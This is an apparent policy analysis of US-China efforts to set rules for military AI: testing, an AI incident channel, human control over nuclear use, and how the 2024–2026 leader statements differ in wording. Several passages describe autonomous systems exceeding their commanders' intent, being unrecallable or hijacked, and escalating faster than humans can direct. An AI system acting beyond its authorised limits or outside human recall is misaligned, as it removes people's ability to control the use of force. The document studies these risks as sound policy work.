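# Joint US-China rules for military AI: testing, crisis channels and nuclear command and control

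## How military AI could cause a clash neither side wants

Military AI ranges from software that advises commanders to weapons that select targets themselves. The United States and China lead its development, both have nuclear weapons, and their ships and aircraft still have dangerous encounters. Their leaders have begun to agree, mostly in words, that humans must stay in control. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Frudd 2026).

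Experts who want working rules for military AI repeatedly recommend testing it properly before relying on it, keeping a channel open between the US and Chinese governments for emergencies, and keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. All three safeguards are meant to prevent inadvertent war, meaning a fight that neither government chose to start.

### The systems and the agreements

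A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions to a person, who then decides. It might combine radar tracks and satellite pictures into a list of probable targets for an officer to approve. An autonomous weapon, once somebody activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone may or may not be an autonomous weapon. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a commission that advises the US Congress that a vehicle's lack of a crew indicates little about how far it can act by itself. A remote pilot may steer a drone throughout, or the drone may navigate, choose a target and fire without help. Many designs fall in between.

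AI that supports human decisions is often safer than AI that acts on its own. But people tend to defer to a machine's recommendations, which researchers call automation bias, and an officer with only seconds to check a recommendation may add very little judgment of their own.

Nuclear command, control and communications, often shortened to NC3, is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. AI can enter this chain well before the launch order, for instance in software that scans sensor data for signs of incoming missiles. Qi (2026), writing from Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that AI spread through many points of a large human-machine system is a harder problem at the strategic level than a machine that can order a launch.

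In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre distinguish two broad kinds of agreement on military AI: arms control and confidence-building measures. Under arms control, states agree not to develop, produce, field or use certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, such as sharing information, notifying each other of movements, admitting observers or agreeing on how their forces should behave when they meet. The two categories can overlap. A promise to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions sounds like arms control because it gives up a possible use of AI, but Horowitz and Scharre list it as a confidence-building measure. They reason that states would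 mostly sign such a promise only if it matched what they already did, so cheating by one would do little harm to the other.

The steps that Washington and Beijing took in September 2026, a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, are confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026) classifies them this way in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* because they don't restrain either country's innovation, don't change the balance of AI power, and have no enforcement or verification.

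### What the two militaries do with AI

Lonergan lists military uses of AI that include collecting and analysing intelligence, recommending targets, supporting command decisions, steering vehicles and finding targets autonomously, and routine office work. Qi writes that the United States and China have already built AI widely into weapons and support platforms, where it speeds up intelligence processing and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. For larger operations, he writes, both are exploring software that merges intelligence from many sources and helps commanders allocate firepower.

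Evidence about China's military AI is limited because satellite images do not show software and Beijing publishes little. In early 2024, Stokes judged that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, probably already used basic AI for some surveillance work and would soon use it for maintenance and logistics. He cited a news report of a 2023 test of AI for artillery targeting, but thought none of the PLA's lethal weapons yet had meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. Two years later, Qi described something more advanced. The difference may be partly real progress and partly a matter of definition, since software can speed up a strike without choosing the target.

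Chinese planners describe military modernisation in three stages: mechanization, which means modern equipment; informatization, which means linking that equipment through networks; and "intelligentization", which means building AI and related technologies into the whole force. In 2020, Stokes notes, Beijing set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. The theory behind intelligentization is that war is a contest between systems. An army need not sink every enemy ship if it can break the satellite links, data networks and supply lines the ships depend on. Finding those weak points during a battle requires handling more data, faster, than human staffs can manage, so Chinese military experts are interested in a "command brain", software that would help plan operations. Stokes expected more caution about strategic decisions, because the technology is immature and party leaders insist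 on tight political control, above all of nuclear weapons.

American policy has moved in the same direction with more publicity. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* describes a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out steps towards an AI-first force. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology developers to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), a four-star officer will lead the command, which will have some of the powers of a military service. The Pentagon rarely creates new commands; it has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Korea Times'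 *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Much of the motive came from the war in Ukraine, where by one estimate drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties.

The Pentagon is still planning its Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) and wants it in place by 1 October 2027, according to Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026). The money to start it depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October, as Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Support in Congress still looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. U.S. Southern Command already has a regional body with nearly the same name, which it announced in April in *Southcom establishes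 Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

The United States and China watch each other closely. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes his remarks and quotes Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who saw signs in February that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

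### Three paths to a clash

The first path to a clash starts when a machine does something nobody wanted. Defense One (2020) described a scenario in which Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia was developing, gets lost and enters another state's territorial waters. An unarmed Chinese or American vehicle that strayed across a disputed line in the South China Sea would be less serious, but still serious, because a government can treat a border crossing as a provocation even if nobody fires.

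Such a vehicle might malfunction. AI systems often fail abruptly in conditions they weren't trained for, and there is hardly any real data for training them on rare events, especially a nuclear attack. But a system can also work as designed and still do more than its commander intended. In their January 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre imagine a national leader whose order amounts to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain understands what that means when a rival's patrol boat comes too close. They argued that even the most advanced AI could not interpret such an order at all. That claim is now dated, because language models handle loose instructions far better than they did then. But it is still true that a commander cannot foresee every situation a drone will meet, so whoever sets its rules has to make choices in advance that a leader would rather make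 at the time.

Commanders cannot always recall an autonomous vehicle. One reason to make a vehicle autonomous is so that it can keep operating after it loses contact with its controllers, but during that time leaders who change their minds cannot stop it. Soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 for a similar reason, because news of the peace treaty had not reached them. The Chinese theory of attacking networks first would make the problem worse, since China would try to cut the same links that American officers would need to recall their own drones.

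Haste makes such failures more likely. If each military suspects the other will field a system early, both have a reason to cut testing short. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety, a term they think describes the danger better than "arms race." Hegseth plans to sort good systems from bad in exercises and, when possible, in combat. That will produce more evidence about whether drones hit their targets than about how they behave near a Chinese patrol ship in peacetime, when the right action is usually to do nothing.

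On the second path, the accident itself may be small, and the damage comes from how the other government interprets it. Suppose an American AI system interferes with part of China's nuclear command network. According to the experts in The Straits Times, Beijing might have minutes to decide whether Washington had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, points out that such a system could have malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or fallen under an intruder's control. From inside the damaged network, any of these may look just like an attack the US president ordered.

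Governments have always had some doubt about whether a rival's captain was following orders. With an autonomous system, they also have to ask whether any person intended the action. *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that militaries tend to judge each other by the worst case. Qi adds that AI-assisted reconnaissance may help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces. If the weaker side doubts that it could retaliate after a first strike, it may feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them, and an odd event in its command network then looks like the start of an attack. Conversely, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, gives confidence in the ability to retaliate as a reason for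 states to take fewer dangerous risks with nuclear AI.

Horowitz and Scharre say AI could also help avoid some conflicts, because better collection and analysis of intelligence might let each government judge the other's strength more accurately. But that benefit builds up over months of observation, and it may not help much in the few minutes after an unexplained intrusion.

The third path needs no malfunction. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, again in The Straits Times, describes how it could happen in cyberspace: one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other side mistakes that response for an attack, and it retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans "hyperwar", for fighting that moves too fast for people to direct. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense,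 asked how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster, even if they decide badly. Each side may prefer to keep people in charge and still remove them step by step for fear of being slower. Decision-support systems can have the same effect even with an officer nominally in charge, if recommendations arrive faster than the officer can weigh them.

This third path is the most speculative. Horowitz and Scharre point to financial markets, where even simple trading programs have interacted in ways nobody planned, but a market is a loose analogy for two armies. In 2021 they also warned against talk of an AI arms race and saw something closer to the ordinary adoption of new technology, a judgement that is harder to sustain after the announcements of 2026. The third path is awkward for anyone drafting rules because ordinary testing does not prevent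 it. The American and Chinese systems may each pass all of their own country's tests without anyone having tested them against each other. A hotline does not prevent it either, at least in the first seconds, but Jiang still wants one because a government could use it to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side's leaders decide what to do next.

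### Where the safeguards come from

The crisis channel has the longest history. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by warships and provided for regular consultation, though neither agreement reduced weapons. Imbrie and Kania's 2019 CSET brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, applied this approach to AI. Worried about militaries rushing to deploy untested systems, they proposed that the United States pursue safety and security measures with China and Russia to correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent and guard against inadvertent escalation. They also raised a concern that has persisted since, that helping a rival make its AI safer may help it field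 better weapons sooner. A later CSET article suggested that discussions of how to test and validate AI could extend to contacts between the US and Chinese militaries. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in the journal Orbis, made the general case for using Cold War confidence-building measures as a model. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, also argued publicly for such measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

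In a 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed measures on testing, encounters between autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, as ideas to examine rather than a programme to adopt. On testing, they suggested that leaders stress its importance in public, that militaries publish how they test without revealing what a given system can do, and that states work towards common standards, which nobody could enforce. For encounters between machines, they proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", with notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultation between militaries and possibly a hotline. Rules on a drone's behaviour are practical for a drafter because outsiders can observe it, even though they cannot inspect the drone's code. On nuclear weapons, they proposed human control over every launch decision and a ban on uncrewed platforms that carry such weapons.

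Nuclear command and control has since drawn the most attention. *Averting AI Armageddon*, a February 2025 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, is devoted to the subject and covers the United States, China and Russia together. By September 2026, Sisson and Jiang were asking for more than human control of the launch decision. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, as well as the hotline. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals. Testing has made the least progress. Qi listed hotlines first among the things the two countries might do together, and qualified limited sharing of testing practices with "perhaps even, in the future".

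## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have signed no joint text on military AI. After their meetings, the two governments usually publish separate summaries, called readouts, or an official describes the result in a speech or interview. Neither government needs the other's approval for its readout, so the two accounts of a meeting can differ. Anyone who wants to base a rule on these statements has to know who chose each phrase and whether the other government has published the same thing.

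### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to set up government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Geopolitechs likened to "setting up the table" in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, but neither announced a major agreement.

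The Geneva meeting therefore produced no text that a drafter could quote, but it set a precedent by showing that the two governments could meet about AI alone. They were slow to hold another such meeting. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote from Tsinghua University in early September 2026 that Geneva was still their most recent official dialogue on AI, more than two years later.

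The Lima statement came six months after Geneva. According to the White House readout, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most precise statement the leaders have put in writing about machines and the use of force, since it specifies one decision and one class of weapon. The phrase doesn't mention AI, so it would rule out a simple automatic trigger as well as a neural network, and it can be applied without first settling what counts as AI.

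The statement is also narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not software that warns of an incoming attack, recommends nuclear targets or carries the order to the forces. It does not cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks on the other side's command network. The two presidents agreed that there was a need, but neither committed in the statement to change anything or to show the other that his forces already complied.

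The Lima statement's status under Trump is uncertain. The AI items that the two governments published after the Washington summit of September 2026 do not repeat it. Xi did say in Washington that AI must stay under human control, which Lonergan sees as similar to the Lima statement. But Xi was referring to AI in general and did not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons, so his statement is broader than the Lima statement and harder to apply to any particular system.

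### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Telegraph India's summary of the American fact sheet, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, covers trade boards, rare earths, Boeing aircraft, beef, Iran and North Korea but doesn't mention AI. A newspaper summary can leave things out, so this is weak evidence that the fact sheet itself omitted AI.

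US officials took the next step on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. They proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". China also announced that the two sides had discussed AI, through Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which places the discussion within consultations on economic and trade issues. So the AI dialogue grew out of a trade negotiation, with the Treasury leading for the United States, and neither government's published item on it mentions a role for the armed forces.

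The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China published a numbered list the next day, which Xinhua reproduced in full in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording.

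| Point | White House fact sheet | China's eight-point list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "SI" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
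| Military use of AI | Not in the passage on AI | Not in the item on AI |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The differences are small, but a drafter would have to settle each one.

The White House said the two countries had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). China's list has no such item. When asked about it, China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The reply is courteous but neither accepts nor rejects the White House's claim.

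In American official texts, "SI" (superintelligence) means AI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, as he explained in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than people. A Chinese official using that definition could argue that a faulty but ordinary targeting program had not caused an "SI incident". The phrase "applicable technologies" doesn't settle the question, because nobody has published a list of them. A joint text could avoid the dispute with one line stating that SI and AI mean the same thing.

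The dates don't quite match either, since a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, most likely the New York talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a second English version of the Chinese outcomes, uses "round" instead of "exchange". It is a news report that paraphrases the list, so the numbered version is safer to quote.

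China's public statements about AI that week went beyond its eight-item list. According to the Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan also quotes, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi later presented this proposal as an agreement between the two heads of state, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But neither the point about misuse nor the one about human control appears in China's list or the American passage on AI. The text that officials had probably negotiated contained only the dialogue and the channel.

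Neither item on AI mentions weapons, armed forces or nuclear command, although China's 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan cites, had warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. In September 2026 China put military matters in a separate sentence after the eight points. In that sentence, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but there is no reference to AI. The White House recorded that Trump had called for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese list omits this call, which was Trump's position rather than an agreement.

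Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump then narrowed expectations, telling reporters as Xi went home that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up".

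A drafter can therefore treat only three things from September as common ground: a dialogue about risks and benefits, an exchange planned for about November, and an incident channel that both governments intended to create. These are commitments to talk, and the leaders had made similar ones before. In November 2023 and again in May 2026, they had agreed to start government talks on AI. But the incident channel was new, and the September statements were the only pair of texts on AI in 2026 in which the two governments used nearly the same words.

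### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. "We also expect to exchange best practices", he said, for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", a subject missing from the September texts. He expected a similar exchange on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the remarks, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried the same sentence in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

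Bessent's speech is the nearest either government has come to a joint statement on testing, but he said "expect" and did not claim that China had agreed. China's September list doesn't mention testing. His phrase about models "before their release" fits a company preparing a chatbot or a coding assistant for customers, whereas armed forces accept a targeting system from a contractor, train with it and field it, often in secret. A drafter could ask for the exchange to include military systems, but could not cite this speech as a promise that it would.

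Only six weeks earlier, Trump had been reluctant to open anything up. That reluctance is compatible with sharing "best practices", a phrase officials choose when they mean to share methods, because governments can explain how they test a model without handing over the model or its results. It is unclear from Trump's public statements whether he would accept even that.

According to Sputnik, Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. This is slightly more specific than the September texts, which set no threshold for seriousness, though he didn't define "serious". A government could also send a warning without agreeing to answer questions about it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would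 happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The public accounts of what they decided about AI come from Xinhua, Bessent and Trump, and each describes a different commitment.

According to Xinhua, which published the first account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control" (translation from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). As worded, this was Xi's proposal, but the Chinese readout did record a mutual pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. None of these reports mentions military decisions.

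Global Times reports Xi speaking of "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) translates the same remark as "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. An American reader may think of accidents and malfunctions, but Lonergan observes that China also judges AI risks by how they affect the security of the regime and the party. A joint text in two languages would have to specify which risks it covered.

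Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

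Bessent's three versions set different limits. The first covers every military decision, the second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the launch of major operations. Suppose an officer sends a swarm of drones to watch a strait and the swarm sinks a patrol boat. Under the first version, a person must have taken part in the decision to fire. Under the second, that requirement applies only if sinking one boat counts as a major action. Under the third, the officer's order to send the drones may be enough. Bessent was answering questions on television and may not have meant to draw these distinctions, but a negotiator who wanted a weaker rule could choose whichever version suited.

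All three are broader than the Lima statement because they reach beyond nuclear weapons, but weaker because being "involved" in a decision is a lower standard than controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that wartime pressure could cause automation bias unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

Trump described the result more broadly and did not mention military uses. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted by Frudd). At the White House on 20 November he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi were therefore "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. His future tense suggests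 that the work was still to come, and "joint guardrails" might mean the rule that Bessent described, safety rules on commercial models, or something the leaders hadn't yet discussed.

Trump's tone has still changed. In September he resisted new guardrails, arguing that the United States was ahead, and two months later he announced joint ones with its main competitor. But at the same summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

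Bessent was well placed to know what was agreed, since he accompanied Trump to Shenzhen and, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, leads for the administration on relations with China. His claim is also compatible with Xinhua's, since AI that always remains under human control would not launch major operations by itself. However, VOA reported the following week that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement, and the White House did not answer Frudd's request for comment. In the recent dispute over the name "super intelligence", Washington announced that China had agreed to something and Beijing declined to confirm it.

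Trump and Xi most likely discussed keeping people in charge of military AI without either objecting to the principle. It is much less certain that Xi accepted any of Bessent's three sentences as a limit on the PLA. A drafter can cite the Shenzhen understanding as grounds for proposing a written rule, but the rule's wording remains open.

### Where things stood in early December

No English-language report seems to have confirmed that the November exchange took place. Officials may have met quietly, or Chinese media may have covered a meeting that others missed. The exchange may also have been the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, where the leaders discussed AI. The Korea Times interpreted "next exchange" that way in September, but two days before the meeting EconoTimes still described separate talks as due. A conversation between presidents is also a poor substitute for a session like Geneva,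 where officials can go through definitions. The September texts don't specify who should meet, so either government could claim to have kept its word.

The incident channel appears to have changed little since September. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides were still establishing it, and neither government seems to have announced that it was open.

The White House does not seem to have published a fact sheet on the Shenzhen meeting either, though it issued one after each of the summits in May and September. The Straits Times reported on 20 November that Washington had yet to publish its own account, and VOA's report a few days later suggests the same. Until a fact sheet appears, the Chinese readout is the only official written record of the meeting, and the military clause is missing from every report of it cited here.

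Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), and the plan could include a sentence on military AI. They also expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported, and could agree on a military AI text there.

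| Commitment | Form | Scope | Undefined words | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Geneva, May 2024) | One meeting, with separate readouts | AI in general | None, as there was no agreed text | The AI dialogue of 2026 takes over |
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, November 2024) | Phrase in the White House readout | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "human control", "decision to use" | Trump and Xi could reaffirm it in writing |
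| AI dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Matching items in the US fact sheet and the Chinese list | Risks and benefits of AI, with no military clause | "SI", "applicable technologies", "exchange" | Confirm whether the November exchange took place, and set a date and delegations for another |
| AI incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Matching items in the same two texts | AI incidents, with no military clause | "incident", and Bessent's "serious" | Name the offices at each end and announce that it is open |
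| Human control of AI and prevention of misuse (Washington, September 2026; Shenzhen repeats human control) | Chinese readouts and Wang Yi's summary | All AI | "human control", "misuse", "abuse" | Find matching American words |
| Exchange of testing practices (10 November 2026) | An expectation in Bessent's speech | Advanced models before release | "best practices", "advanced models", "human judgment" | Obtain Chinese agreement, and ask whether military systems count |
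| Shenzhen understanding (19 November 2026) | Bessent's television interview | "any military decisions", or only "major" actions or operations | "involved", "autonomous", "major" | Write one version that both governments publish |
| "Joint guardrails" (20 November 2026) | Trump's remarks to reporters | Not stated | "guardrails" | Establish whether they cover military AI |

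## Defining human control so that both sides mean the same thing

Suppose Washington and Beijing wrote Bessent's account of Shenzhen into a joint text and promised that AI would not act autonomously in major military actions. Each side could sincerely keep the promise and still do things the other would call a breach. One navy might consider a drone under human control because a person launched it, while the other might consider it under control only as long as someone can call it back. Tianjiao Jiang raised this problem in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which he wrote with Melanie Sisson. The Straits Times reported that he wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

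Other parts of an agreement depend on this definition. Engineers can't test whether a system stays under human control, and officers can't report that it has escaped, without knowing what control means. The definition also determines how much the two militaries would have to change. The loosest would let them carry on as they are, while the strictest would outlaw ship defences that both navies already use.

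### Approval, veto and advance limits

People who call for human control usually mean one of three arrangements. Under approval, the machine finds a target and waits for a person to agree to that particular strike. Under a veto, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. Under advance limits, a person decides where, when and against what the machine may act, and it then acts alone within those limits.

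Approval fails when the person has too little time or information to disagree. A veto requires a working communications link and an attentive operator, and in a fast engagement the weapon may fire before the operator can intervene. Limits set in advance still work when the link goes down, but whoever sets them has to foresee the situations the weapon will meet. For example, a drone that may attack any warship in a set area of sea will also attack one that entered the area to pick up survivors.

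Military writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", who gives approval, "on the loop", who holds a veto, or "out of the loop". The last term is a poor name for advance limits, because it covers both a drone confined to one small patch of sea and a drone with no limits at all. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in reply to Sisson that governments should not treat the arrangements as interchangeable. He would insist on a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He thought some surveillance and logistics systems could run without constant control, as long as people can trace afterwards what the systems did. But "in or on" still leaves negotiators to choose between approval and a veto, which is the main dispute over lethal strikes.

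### What each government has written

The main American text is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last reissued in January 2023. It requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to check that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it doesn't apply to cyber capabilities. Some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from the most senior review.

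The United States deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. It also gave the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends, and who may control every function of the weapon while exercising almost no judgment. By the same reasoning, a commander who thinks hard about where and when to release a weapon, and then doesn't intervene, may have exercised enough judgment. The directive therefore allows people to set limits in advance in some circumstances, and it never requires them to approve each strike.

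American practice may be moving further from approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would replace approval with a veto. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though it also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice rather than future systems. But "critical" has the same weakness as "major" in Bessent's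 account, since the military that makes the decision also decides whether it was critical.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, so the deadline was 3 September. The note also suggests that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version since, so the January 2023 wording is the latest that a drafter can quote with confidence.

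The White House memorandum, which may indicate what comes next, requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines this as people being able to watch how a system works and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is closest to a veto but weaker, because an engineer who fixes the software after a wrongful strike has also taken corrective action. Congress may add its own language, since a Senate committee approved rules on the subject in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions, although he starts by complaining that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. Because the US definitions may change, a joint text should define its own terms. If it merely cited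 the directive, the Pentagon could change what the United States had promised by revising the directive.

China's wording relies more on the power to stop a weapon. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on states to keep weapon systems under human control at all times and to make sure that people can halt them at any moment. It went into more detail in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five features:

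- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can end the operation once it has started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances or target.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time and use them in keeping with the laws of war.

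The list of unacceptable features may prohibit very little. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a manufacturer can avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, and few armies want a weapon without one. The description of acceptable weapons is stricter, because "at any time" is a hard condition to meet for anything that operates underwater or under jamming. Chinese diplomats have kept to the general principle since. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry said that weapon systems must "always remain under human control", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That phrase alone leaves unclear whether the power to suspend a weapon would be enough.

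The American and Chinese positions differ on a drone swarm that loses contact with its commander. Under the American directive, the commander may have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area and the targets carefully. Under the Chinese paper, the swarm seems to fall outside the acceptable category because nobody can suspend it, but it would not meet all five tests for the unacceptable category either. The positions can also differ on a weapon that has a reliable off switch but whose operator doesn't understand why it picks its targets. It would satisfy China's requirement that people can stop it, but an American reviewer might reject it for lack of human judgment.

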